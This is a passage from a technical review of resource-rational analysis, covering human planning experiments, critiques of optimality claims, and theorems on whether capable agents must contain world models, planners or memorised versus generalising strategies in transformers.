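The theory based on planning time with iterative deepening predicted people's answers best among the theories that derive subgoals from an optimum. This search method stores little besides its current route, which fits with a small working memory, although the model does not penalize memory use. A rule of thumb called *betweenness*, which scores a place by how often it lies on the shortest routes between other places, predicted people's answers even better. Its choices closely resemble those of the iterative-deepening model, so Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as an approximation. If so, the limit on planning time explains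 why people choose the subgoals they do, but people don't choose them by comparing planning times.

The evidence also relies on what people said about their subgoals. When several routes were equally short, the routes people took agreed with the subgoals they later named in 75.3% of cases, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The link is statistically significant but small.

### How much people plan

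Planning with limited resources requires choosing which possible futures to consider and when to stop. A computer task makes these choices visible. A participant moves through a web of 17 places in three steps and gains or loses 5 or 10 points at each place they reach. The points are hidden until the participant clicks on a place, and each click causes a three-second delay. The model of ideal planning calculates after each click whether to click again or start moving, to maximise the expected points minus a penalty for each click.

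Suppose the best route found so far is worth 5 points. On another route, the known points add up to 0 and one place is still hidden. Clicking on that place helps only if it holds 10 points, which has a probability of ¼ and would improve the result by 5. The click is worth 1.25 points on average, so it makes sense only if the charge for clicking is lower. If the best route were already worth 10, the click would be worth nothing. A good planner should therefore stop clicking when one route is far enough ahead of the next best.

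Participants came fairly close to this ideal. They earned 0.92 fewer points per round than the best strategy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. On average, 81.5% of their clicks continued a route that looked best at the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicks. They also stopped clicking sooner when one route was ahead, though its lead affected them much less than it did the ideal planner.

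A second experiment varied where the large gains and losses appeared on each route. The ideal planner checked the start of every route when they came first, and followed one route to the end before trying another when they came last. People changed their search order in the same direction. In a third experiment, participants could click on places in any order, and they often began at the end when the largest rewards were there. But they also worked forward more often than the model predicted. When rewards were equally variable everywhere, 92.4% of their clicks followed on from a place they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the ideal planner.

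*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes searching a tree of possible futures as the main framework for research on human planning. With *K* options at each of *N* steps, the tree has *K*ᴺ sequences, so people can search only a small part of it. Ordinary choices reveal little about how they search it. In a widely used task with two successive choices, people seem to combine planning with habits learned from past rewards. But researchers have since shown that sophisticated habits can look like planning, and that people who plan but misunderstand the task can seem to be acting out of habit.

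Models can differ in more ways in larger games. Four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board, for example, has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. The model that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe combines planning with rules of thumb. It scores positions by simple patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and uses these scores to search the most promising moves first and drop poor ones. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as people do. Researchers fitted the model to players' moves and found that experts search deeper than novices and overlook fewer patterns.

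For chess, Kuperwajs and colleagues report that no model yet describes how people plan move by move. But in 12.5 million online games, players seemed to think longer in positions where a chess engine gained more from a deep search than from a shallow one. This tendency was greater among stronger players. The finding supports the idea that people think longer when doing so is more useful, but it provides little evidence about the mechanism that determines how long they think.

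### Could any behaviour count as optimal?

Critics of resource-rational analysis say its fifth step gives researchers too much freedom. A researcher can change the goal, the available operations and their costs until the model fits, and for most laboratory tasks some set of assumptions will make people look nearly optimal. Suppose a person has only the fast and slow systems in the earlier table and uses the fast one with 20 points at stake. At the listed costs, this loses 2 points compared with using the slow one. If we assume that slow thinking costs this person 4 points instead of 1, using the fast system becomes optimal.

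The problem appears in real data on people's tendency to give too little weight to stated probabilities. People could be deciding optimally with a distorted sense of the probabilities, or equally, deciding badly with a more accurate one. The critics conclude that researchers must fix the limits in a model before using it to make claims about how rational people are. The procedure is also hard to refute because Lieder and Griffiths allow an analysis to end with a substantial misfit if researchers have made reasonable attempts to model the limits accurately.

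Fleig-Goldstein replies that the method is useful because a departure from the optimum can point to a limit that researchers had overlooked. He compares this with how astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, they kept Newton's law and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be. To guard against inventing limits to save the theory, he requires a new limit to improve predictions in cases other than the one that suggested it. Nobody has yet shown this for the costs that Icard estimated in the work on categories.

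The person with the fast and slow systems shows how such a test could work. Slow thinking raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, so if its effort is equivalent to losing 4 points, the person will switch to it once more than 4/0.15, or about 27 points, are at stake. An experimenter can test this prediction with new stakes. The comparison with Neptune is limited, however, because astronomers could see the planet through a telescope, whereas psychologists usually have to infer mental effort from more behaviour.

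The studies of thinking systems, subgoals and planning meet this standard to different degrees. Milli and colleagues accounted for a division that psychologists had already proposed. Correa and colleagues registered their experiment in advance, and their models derive subgoals from the map without fitting a penalty for thinking to each person. But they tried three search methods and used the data to identify the best one.

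In the planning task, the researchers built environments that called for different orders of search, so the model predicted the direction of the change before anyone took part. But they fitted the model's penalty for each click to each participant, and they added the preference for working forward after seeing the model's errors. They then tested this preference on a new task, in which participants looked up hotel prices to plan a road trip. The ideal planner predicted people's choices best when it included the preference; otherwise, breadth-first search did. The revision passed this test on new data, although nobody has shown which resource limit, if any, causes the preference.

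Changing a limit directly gives stronger evidence that it shapes the mechanism than inferring the limit does. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* describes an experiment in which people made three successive choices. They planned a few steps ahead and relied on habit to value whatever came after. Under greater time pressure, they planned fewer steps ahead before relying on habit.

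Other gaps are harder to close by adjusting a penalty on mental effort. *Bounds of Bounded Optimality* (2023) points out that accounts of limited mental resources do not easily explain why different kinds of thinking have such different limits. People recognise faces without effort but find two-digit arithmetic hard, and a single limit on mental effort does not explain the difference. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, adds that researchers often fix how the mind represents a problem and optimise only the procedure that works on it. In his view this leaves out half of the problem, because a procedure that takes little effort with one representation may take much more with another. Correa and colleagues, for instance, optimise the choice of subgoals but take the map of places and connections as given.

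### What carries over to AI

The five steps can be applied to systems other than brains, and researchers have begun to apply similar analyses to transformers. In some ways the method suits artificial networks better. Engineers know how many parameters and layers a network has and how much data it learned from, so they have to guess fewer of its limits. They can also change one limit and train the network again, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they narrowed their Manhattan network. Psychologists can give a person less time to think, but they cannot enlarge that person's working memory and observe how they would have developed with it.

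AI systems may not share the particular limits of human thinking. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that AI planning programs do not have to respect them. Some brain recordings suggest that people simulate a plan at around 800 milliseconds per step, although faster sequences also occur. At that pace, a person would need about 86 days to examine the 9.3 million intersections that Dijkstra's algorithm examined in 2.2 seconds on the European road network. A computer can also hold far more information than human working memory. Copies of a program can work on many decisions at once, so time spent on one decision need not leave less time for others, as it does for a person with a limited lifespan.

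These differences can change the predicted structure, just as using a faster machine changed the choice between a rule and a search. If the penalty for thinking were a tenth as large in the example of the three systems, the slow system would score 0.85, 5.60 and 18.90 at the three stakes. The fast system would still score 0.80, 4.80 and 16.00, which is lower at every stake, so there would be no reason to keep it. An argument for why people have two systems therefore doesn't establish that a machine should have them.

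The growth of the tree of possible futures carries over to machines, because it comes from the task, not the brain. With 30 options at each step, a machine 900 times as fast can look only two steps further ahead in a full search. The Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol, used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, so its search could ignore most of the tree. Human players of four-in-a-row seem to combine search and quick judgement in much the same way, with far less computing power.

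## Does good behaviour from a limited system imply a world model and a planner?

We know AlphaGo plans because engineers built a search procedure into it. With most trained networks, we know much more about how well they perform than about how they do it. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. According to *Agent structure problem*, the question became popular when Wentworth (2022) described his own version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*.

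Wentworth wants to show that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very likely contains a world model and a search process. The search process is a module that takes in a problem, from a broad range of problems, and returns a plan. The world model is a module that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. The rest of the system interacts with the two modules only through these inputs and outputs. Robustness is part of the premise because simple things can have large effects. A reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that a virus steers many people toward coughing without any model or plan. Another replied that immune systems adapt, so a virus that does not evolve cannot keep doing this.

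*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* outlines how a proof might go. Starting with a class of policies and a class of environments, one would run every policy in every environment for a set time, discard the policies that perform too poorly, and ask what structure the rest share. Altair wants a formula for the least agent structure a policy can have, given its length, running time and performance. He says he has neither a theorem nor a conjecture, because he has not yet defined most of the quantities involved, including the amount of agent structure. The agent structure problem is therefore a research programme, and the several proved results that bear on it establish much less than Wentworth's conclusion.

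### Why performance alone proves nothing

Any policy that runs for a limited time, with a limited number of possible observations, has a look-up table with exactly the same behaviour. The table lists every possible history of observations and the action to take after each. It performs as well as the policy but has no world model or search process.

Such tables soon become enormous. With 10 possible observations at each step, there are 100 possible histories after two steps and 10²⁰ after twenty. If the policy chooses between two actions, each entry takes one bit. The entries for the twentieth step alone then take up 12.5 million terabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for a network with a trillion two-byte parameters.

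Altair therefore proposes an upper limit on a policy's *description length*, the number of bits needed to write it down. A table of 10²⁰ entries exceeds any realistic limit, so a policy that performs just as well within the limit must be a compressed version of the table. He hopes that agent structure comes from this compression. Because very short programs cannot do much, he sets the limit no lower than the length of a policy that is an agent.

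A short description need not describe a planner. In the grid city, the rule of thumb for giving directions is shorter than a map and a route planner, so tightening the limit on length excludes the planner first. The planner has an advantage only if the environments vary in ways that defeat simple rules, for example by including cities with closed streets. This is why Altair wants a diverse class of environments.

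A limit on description length doesn't exclude every lookup table, because a short program might contain a planner, use it once to fill in a huge table, and from then on only look up answers. Excluding the finished table also requires a limit on memory. Garrabrant's longer version of the question allows for such cases by also counting agent-like architecture in a program's causal history, such as the planner that computed the table.

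### A small theorem about loops

Altair suggests another way to exclude tables: enlarge the set of environments until the table has too few entries to cover them. The research fellowship at Dovetail, the group where he works, has produced a small theorem based on this idea. It concerns policies that run on *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton reads its input one symbol at a time, and each symbol either moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one. Here the input encodes the goal and everything that has happened so far, and the automaton's final state determines the action.

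The environment keeps growing, and the number of goals grows with it. A policy's performance is the sum of its success probabilities over all starting points and goals. Its *robustness* is how fast this sum grows as the environment grows. A table policy has a finite number of entries and uses the same default action for all other inputs.

Suppose trips start at the centre of an endless grid city, and a table with 1,000 entries has "go north" as its default action. About 4 million destinations lie within 1,000 blocks north or south and 1,000 blocks east or west. Always going north reaches 1,000 of them, and the table's entries add at most 1,000 more. As the range of destinations expands, the number of entries stays fixed, so the table's performance grows no faster than that of always going north. The same holds for any finite table. This is the first half of the proof, which shows that no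 table is more robust than the policy that always takes the table's default action.

A policy that is more robust than every constant-action policy cannot be a table, so it must choose each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. Otherwise, a default action and a finite list of exceptions would describe it completely.

Its automaton must have at least two loops of states, if we count a single loop that passes through two different actions as two. A machine with finitely many states must eventually return to a state it has already visited, so every long input leads into a loop. If there were only one loop, with the same action throughout, the automaton could never leave it, because any path out would eventually form another loop. All but finitely many inputs would then end in that loop and produce the same action, which contradicts the previous paragraph.

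A thermostat that turns the heater on after a cold reading and off after a warm one has two such loops. In changeable weather it does better than a heater that is always on or always off, but it has no world model and makes no plans. The loops show only that a policy treats infinitely many inputs alike in at least two different ways, which is far from enough to make it an agent. The only limit the theorem places on the automaton is that it has a finite number of states, which cannot grow with its environment, so the conclusion is the same for ten states as for ten billion.

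### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that seems to support a stronger conclusion, under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat does for a room. If the title were literally true, good control would be enough to show that the regulator has a world model.

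Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this assignment of actions to states as a model. But a regulator that takes the same action in every state also satisfies the theorem, and its policy contains no information about the state. Wentworth does not count the theorem as a solution to his problem, because it concerns only behaviour.

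### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues set out to prove a stronger *selection theorem*, a result about what structure or information a system must have if it performs well enough. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Every state can be reached from every other, and taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. They define a world model as a set of approximately correct values for all these probabilities.

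The agent has to achieve a goal, which can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate *δ* achieves each goal of depth up to *n* with a probability of at least (1 − *δ*) times the highest possible.

Richens and colleagues show how to work out *P* from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot gets through a stiff door on 30% of its pushes, and we want to recover this number. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

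- push at the very start, and then get through the door at most *k* times in ten attempts;
- wait at the very start, and then get through more than *k* times in ten attempts.

The robot's first action only commits it to one of the two options. That action cannot affect how often the door opens, so the robot's best strategy is to pick the likelier option.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* successes | Best opening action |
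|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | wait |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | wait |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | wait |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | push |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | push |

We raise *k* one step at a time until the robot's first action changes from waiting to pushing. An optimal robot changes at *k* = 3. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from this value and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 2.5/10 = 0.25, close to the true 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 might change at *k* = 2, because 38.3% is more than 0.6 times 61.7%, and the estimate would then be 0.15. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model.

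Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate based on the switching point differs from *P* by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0 and *n* = 51, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. A depth of 51 corresponds to 25 attempts, because the opening action counts as one subgoal and each attempt takes two. For the bound to fall to 0.01, the agent has to handle goals of depth 5,001. Even an unreliable agent's behaviour reveals its environment if its goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of 0.75, a depth of 201 again gives a bound of 0.1.

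The bound is much less informative about rare events. For *P* = 0.001 and *n* = 51, a perfect agent's estimate may be off by about 0.006, six times the probability itself. An agent can therefore do well on such goals while knowing almost nothing about unlikely outcomes.

Agents with only immediate goals need no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal about the very next state, its policy puts no limits on any of the transition probabilities. Suppose a robot always presses the left of two buttons when it wants a door to open. This is optimal whether both buttons work 30% of the time or both work 90% of the time, so its choice is compatible with any probability. Only goals with several steps force the agent's choices to depend on the actual probabilities.

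They also tested a simplified version of the algorithm in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. At a depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the algorithm still worked. However, these agents planned their actions with an explicit model they had learned, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model that is known to be there. It doesn't show how well the algorithm works on agents built in other ways.

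### A table that passes the test

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that an agent can do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by choosing the right first action and then moving at random. Because the goals have no time limit, random movement eventually brings the robot back to the door as often as required. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false.

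A look-up table can therefore pass the test. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 25 attempts per goal, the algorithm uses at most 25 opening actions to estimate each probability, or 50,000 in all. A table of the best opening actions takes about 6 kilobytes. A system that combines this table with random movement performs optimally on every goal the algorithm uses. An outside observer can work out all 2,000 probabilities from the table to within 0.1, although the system never predicts an outcome or compares two plans.

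A limit on description length favours a more compact version of this system. For each transition, the 25 stored answers are the same up to the switching point and the opposite from there on. The system can store just the switching point, which takes 5 bits, and compare it with *k* when a goal arrives. This cuts the table from 50,000 bits to 10,000 and turns it into a list of approximate transition probabilities. In this case, scarce memory favours an explicit world model over a list of answers, but it doesn't favour a planner, because the system still needs only one comparison and random movement.

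Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that make random choices, showing that their choices still reveal what they have to know about the environment if their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin for its opening action achieves at least half the best possible success rate on all these goals, but its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

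The extension also covers agents that cannot fully observe their environment. It holds even if every state looks the same to them, because the goals refer to the hidden states. The agent needs to know the odds to choose its first action, even though it may never find out whether it succeeded. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden environment.

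All these results depend on the agent being good at many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate exactly how much an optimal policy reveals about the environment when the agent's only goal is to maximise reward, which varies between states. They treat all possible environments as equally likely before the policy is known. With *n* states and *m* actions, there are *m*ⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. Relabelling the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of *m*ⁿ, or *n* log₂ *m* bits.

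For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. The same environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits leave nearly all of it undetermined. Writing down the policy takes exactly the same number of bits. Harwood and colleagues say they make no claim from their result about the form of an internal world model.

### Average performance and memory

A guarantee for every goal is a strong requirement for a real system. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low average *regret*, where regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. It turns each test into a bet between two options whose probabilities add up to one, much like the robot's two options at the door.

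Suppose one option has an 80% chance of success and the other 20%. An agent that picks the better one 90% of the time succeeds in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of cases, so its regret is 1 − 0.74/0.80 = 7.5%. Always picking the worse option would give a regret of 75%, but only about 4% if the chances were 51% and 49%. An agent with low regret must therefore usually choose correctly when the chances differ widely, but it may still choose badly when they are close.

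In a fully observed environment, this is enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately. With 10,000 attempts per goal and an average regret of 3%, Nayebi's bound limits the average error to about 0.06. The bound also applies to agents that sometimes choose at random.

When the agent cannot see the whole state, we test it with bets on whether a certain observation will follow if it carries out a certain series of actions. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting does not reveal the exact probability in general, since an agent makes the same bet at 60% as at 90%. To recover the probability, we have to ask the agent to choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with various known chances of winning. The point at which it switches to the lottery reveals the probability, just as the switch from waiting to pushing did for the door.

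The theorem about memory is the most useful one for predicting internal structure. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has an 80% chance of following one and a 20% chance of following the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both, so it bets wrongly in one of them. The wrong bet wins 20% of the time instead of 80%, which is a regret of 75%, so the agent's average regret across the two cases is at least 37.5%. An agent with lower regret must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories. Unlike the results about world models, this theorem directly concerns the agent's internal state, although it doesn't specify how the memory stores the difference.

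Nayebi derives two further results from it. One, which he calls *informational modularity*, is that if the tests fall into separate blocks, such as traffic and weather, low regret requires the memory to keep the distinctions that matter in each block. The guarantee is stronger for blocks that come up more often. In the example with 80% and 20%, an average regret of 0.375% means that the memory can confuse at most 2% of the relevant cases in a block that makes up half the tests. For a block that makes up 1% of the tests, the same regret puts no limit on the share of cases the memory can confuse.

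The term implies more than the result shows. The memory must contain information about both traffic and weather, but the same neurons could store both, thoroughly mixed together. Whether a network develops physically separate parts depends on other factors, such as its connections.

The other result gives conditions under which two agents' memories must match. Suppose both agents reach vanishingly low regret on the same tests, and neither memory makes any distinction beyond those that the clear bets require. Their memories must then make the same distinctions, so each memory state in one agent corresponds to a memory state in the other. A prediction about structure needs this kind of result. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that both memories are minimal. A tight memory limit would give a learner a reason to drop unnecessary distinctions, though Nayebi does not prove that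 it would do so, and a network with spare memory has no such reason. Two agents that make the same distinctions can also use them differently, one to plan and the other to trigger stored responses.

Nayebi nevertheless describes modular specialisation and similar regularities as "inevitable structural consequences of task competence". His theorems support this claim for the information a system holds in memory, when the tests require that information, but not for how the system is built.

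In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a related theorem about agents that work in several environments without being told which one they are in. If two environments require different actions in the same place, any agent that is close enough to optimal in both must have different memories when it reaches that place. They also prove that if the memory also contains enough information to predict the value of certain test goals, one can decode from it how actions work in the current environment.

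They illustrate this with a small maze in which a corridor ends in a fork. The agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The results show that an agent that remembers what happened when it first used a control can succeed in seven or eight out of ten tries.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Recurrent network that remembers past positions | 75% |
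| Recurrent network that remembers past positions and actions | 78% |
| Network that receives the last few positions and actions | 88% |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |

When the agents first reached the fork, a simple classifier could not detect from their internal activity whether the controls were swapped. When agents with memory returned after trying one arm, the classifier was right in at least 97% of cases. For the agent without memory, the classifier's accuracy stayed at chance.

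The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. Nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped, so every agent has to guess on first arrival, and none can meet the theorem's standard of near-optimal behaviour in both environments. The 19% success rate also makes memory look more necessary than it is. Choosing an arm at random would succeed half the time, and the network did worse because it often dithered at the fork. Training problems affected other agents too. A recurrent network that was told whether the controls were swapped still succeeded only 78% of the time.

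### From information to mechanism

The theorems of Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes and Nayebi prove that all sufficiently good programs contain some of the same information. The conclusions hold however the system learned and whatever its architecture, which is an advantage, but this also means they apply equally to a planner, a disorganised set of learned responses and the 6-kilobyte table. The route planner uses its world model to predict the effects of its own actions. The theorems show only that an observer who can query the system about many goals could work out those effects.

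Inferring a world model from behaviour can also miss a model that the agent has. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may know its environment well but perform poorly because it plans badly. Their algorithm might then miss the model where examining the agent's internal activity would find it. Similarly, the Manhattan network trained on random walks had a better internal map than its routes suggested.

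Most of these theorems also assume that the system performs well, but not that its resources are limited, so their conclusions are the same for a system with unlimited memory and time as for a small one. To predict a planner from limited resources, we would have to add the assumption that a planner achieves the required performance with the fewest resources. Whether that is true depends on how much memory and time searching takes compared with following rules of thumb.

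An argument that good behaviour implies a world model and a planner would have to rule out a system that a reader of Wentworth's post described. The system starts with some plan and improves it in rounds. In each round, it draws many possible world models at random, scores how well each fits the observations, and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each model, giving more weight to those that fit better. In time, it should arrive at the same plan as a system that first builds one good world model and then searches for a plan. But it never stores a single best model, and its modelling and planning would be hard to separate in its code.

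This doesn't refute Wentworth's claim, which is only that a world model and a search process are very likely. He also expects any disproof to cover every framework that could plausibly describe real systems. The tangled system generally needs more computation than the tidy one, so a limit on running time might exclude it. The same reader suggested trying to prove that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning separate. That result would connect scarce resources to the structure Wentworth has in mind, but none of the theorems above establishes it.

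## Do resource limits predict when a network memorises and when it learns the general rule?

Good performance does not show whether a system has learned a general rule or memorised particular cases, because an observer can recover a world model even from a table of stored answers. Limits on training and size may help to show which it has done. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) drew on resource-rational analysis to derive a formula for how far a small transformer relies on the general rule and how far on memorisation.

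They studied *in-context learning*, in which a network learns a task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. For example, if a user types a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, a language model can reply with the French translation of that word.

### Two ways to predict the next ball

One of the three tasks uses imaginary urns of coloured balls. The network receives a sequence of balls drawn from one urn, each put back before the next draw, and predicts the next colour. Nothing in the input identifies the urn. Training uses a fixed set of *D* urns with different mixes of colours, where *D* is the *task diversity*.

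The *memorising predictor* stores the mix of colours in every training urn. It works out how likely each urn is to have produced the balls so far, and averages the stored mixes with those probabilities as weights. The *generalising predictor* stores no urns and assumes that every possible mix is equally likely. If *n* balls so far include *n*ₖ of colour *k*, and there are *m* colours, it gives the next ball a probability of

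(*n*ₖ + 1)/(*n* + *m*)

of having colour *k*. The memorising predictor is the best possible for the training urns, and the generalising predictor is the best possible for new urns.

Suppose training used only two urns of red and blue balls, one 80% red and the other 20% red. After three reds and a blue, the first urn is 16 times as likely as the second. The memorising predictor therefore gives another red a probability of (16 × 0.8 + 0.2)/17, or 76%, and the generalising predictor gives it 4/6, or 67%. If a new urn is 60% red and 60 of the first 100 balls drawn are red, the memorising predictor assigns almost all of the probability to the 80% urn, so it gives another red a probability of 80%. The generalising predictor gives 61/102, or about 60%.

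The other two tasks have similar pairs of strategies. In linear regression, the network sees lists of numbers, each with a noisy weighted sum of its entries, and has to work out the weights. It can average the sets of weights used in training, or estimate new ones with ridge regression, a standard statistical method. In classification, it sees noisy items with labels, then one of them again without its label. It can recall the label from training, or copy the label of the most similar item in the sequence.

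Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. With few tasks, the networks ended up behaving like the memorising predictor, and with many, like the generalising one. With intermediate numbers of tasks, they first behaved like the generalising predictor and later switched to memorising, a pattern known as *transient generalisation*. This is puzzling because the memorising predictor has lower loss (prediction error) on the training data, and training optimises only for lower loss.

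### The odds of memorising

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the pattern by treating training as a comparison of two hypotheses, *M* for memorising and *G* for generalising. By Bayes' rule, the odds of *M* against *G* are the odds before seeing any data, multiplied by how much better *M* predicts the data than *G* does. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of two terms.

The first term is the evidence from the data. A predictor's loss, *L*, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. With each example, an ideal learner would add Δ*L* = *L*(*G*) − *L*(*M*) to the log odds. Networks learn less efficiently. The gap between their loss and its final value typically shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^*α* after *n* training steps, and adding up these amounts over *N* steps gives a total proportional to *N*^(1−*α*). The evidence is therefore *γN*^(1−*α*)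 Δ*L*, where *γ* is a constant.

The second term comes from *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple solutions. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program for a predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that its probability before training is proportional to 2^(−*K*^*β*), where *β* controls how heavily a given network penalises complexity. The log odds of memorising are then

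*η* = *γN*^(1−*α*) Δ*L* − Δ*C*, with Δ*C* = ln 2 × (*K*(*M*)^*β* − *K*(*G*)^*β*).

The predicted output is an average of the two predictors, with a weight of 1/(1 + *e*^(−*η*)) on memorising. Early in training, *N* is small and the complexity term Δ*C* dominates, so the simpler generalising predictor has most of the weight. If memorising gives a lower loss, the evidence eventually outweighs its extra complexity. The switch comes when *η* = 0, at

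*N*\* = [Δ*C*/(*γ*Δ*L*)]^(1/(1−*α*)).

With *α* = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the complexity term quadruples the switching time. For example, if *γ* = 1, Δ*L* = 0.02 and Δ*C* = 2, the switch comes after (2/0.02)² = 10,000 steps. The weight on memorising is 27% after 2,500 steps and 88% after 40,000. Doubling Δ*C* to 4 delays the switch to 40,000 steps.

Adding urns delays the switch in two ways. The memorising predictor must store more urns, which raises Δ*C*, and the stored urns cover the possible mixes more densely, which lowers Δ*L*. The formula therefore predicts that the switching time grows faster than the number of urns. If the two predictors become indistinguishable on the training data, Δ*L* goes to zero and the switch never happens.

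Wurgaft and colleagues tested this in runs of up to 10 million steps, with up to 512 urns. The switching time did grow faster than the number of urns, but in the last two cases the networks moved toward memorising more slowly than the formula predicted.

### How well the formula fits

The researchers tested the formula on 72 maps of training conditions. Each map covers 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks and shows how the networks behaved at successive points in training. For each map, they fitted the only free parameters, *α*, *β* and *γ*, to 80% of the combinations of *N* and *D* and kept the rest for testing.

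| Task | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation between the predicted weight on memorising and the network's position between the two predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.97 (*R*²) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |

The last column is more informative, because any mixture of the two predictors would match the network wherever they agree. All three parameters were also necessary. Without *β*, the formula penalised complexity much too heavily, and without *α*, it predicted that memorising would take over much too soon.

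This fit is much closer than those in the studies of human planning, but the test is also easier. The combinations kept for testing came from the same grid as those used for fitting, so the formula was mostly interpolating between known results. The formula also doesn't apply at the very start of training, when it would imply that an untrained network generalises perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore use it only once a mixture of the two predictors matches the network reasonably well.

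### Wider networks and larger datasets

Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of the networks' feed-forward layers, from 32 to 512 neurons. Wider networks memorised more, even at levels of task diversity where narrower ones generalised. In the formula, this corresponds to *β* falling exponentially as width increases.

A small change in *β* can greatly change when the switch to memorising happens. Suppose the memorising program takes 10,000 bits and the generalising one takes 2,000. The complexity term is then about 38 with *β* = 0.5 and about 13 with *β* = 0.4. If *α* = 0.5 and nothing else changes, lowering *β* from 0.5 to 0.4 makes the switch come between eight and nine times sooner.

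A plausible reason is that a table of a given size takes up a smaller share of a wider network. But the researchers fitted *β* separately at each width, so the formula describes the effect of width without explaining it.

The result suggests that a larger network trained on the same data will rely more on stored cases and less on a compact rule. If search is also a compact substitute for many stored answers, extra capacity could likewise make a network less likely to develop a planner. But larger networks are usually trained on more data, and more varied data favour the general rule.

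Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this balance in language models. They first trained transformers on random strings, which contain no rule to learn, and found that the networks could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They then trained networks on ordinary text. As the dataset grew, these networks memorised until they reached capacity, then memorised less and generalised more. The networks in the two experiments had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters.

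If the same rate holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. Such a model cannot memorise most of its training data, but it can still store a great many particular facts and phrases.

### Measuring complexity inside the network

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reached a similar trade-off from *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. In this theory, the solution that a Bayesian learner favours after *n* examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

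*nL* + *λ* log *n*,

where *L* is its loss and *λ*, the *local learning coefficient*, is roughly the number of parameters that the solution effectively uses. To estimate *λ*, researchers shift a trained network's parameters slightly and measure how much the loss rises. This makes *λ* a measure of complexity in the network itself, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues' *K* measures the length of a separate program.

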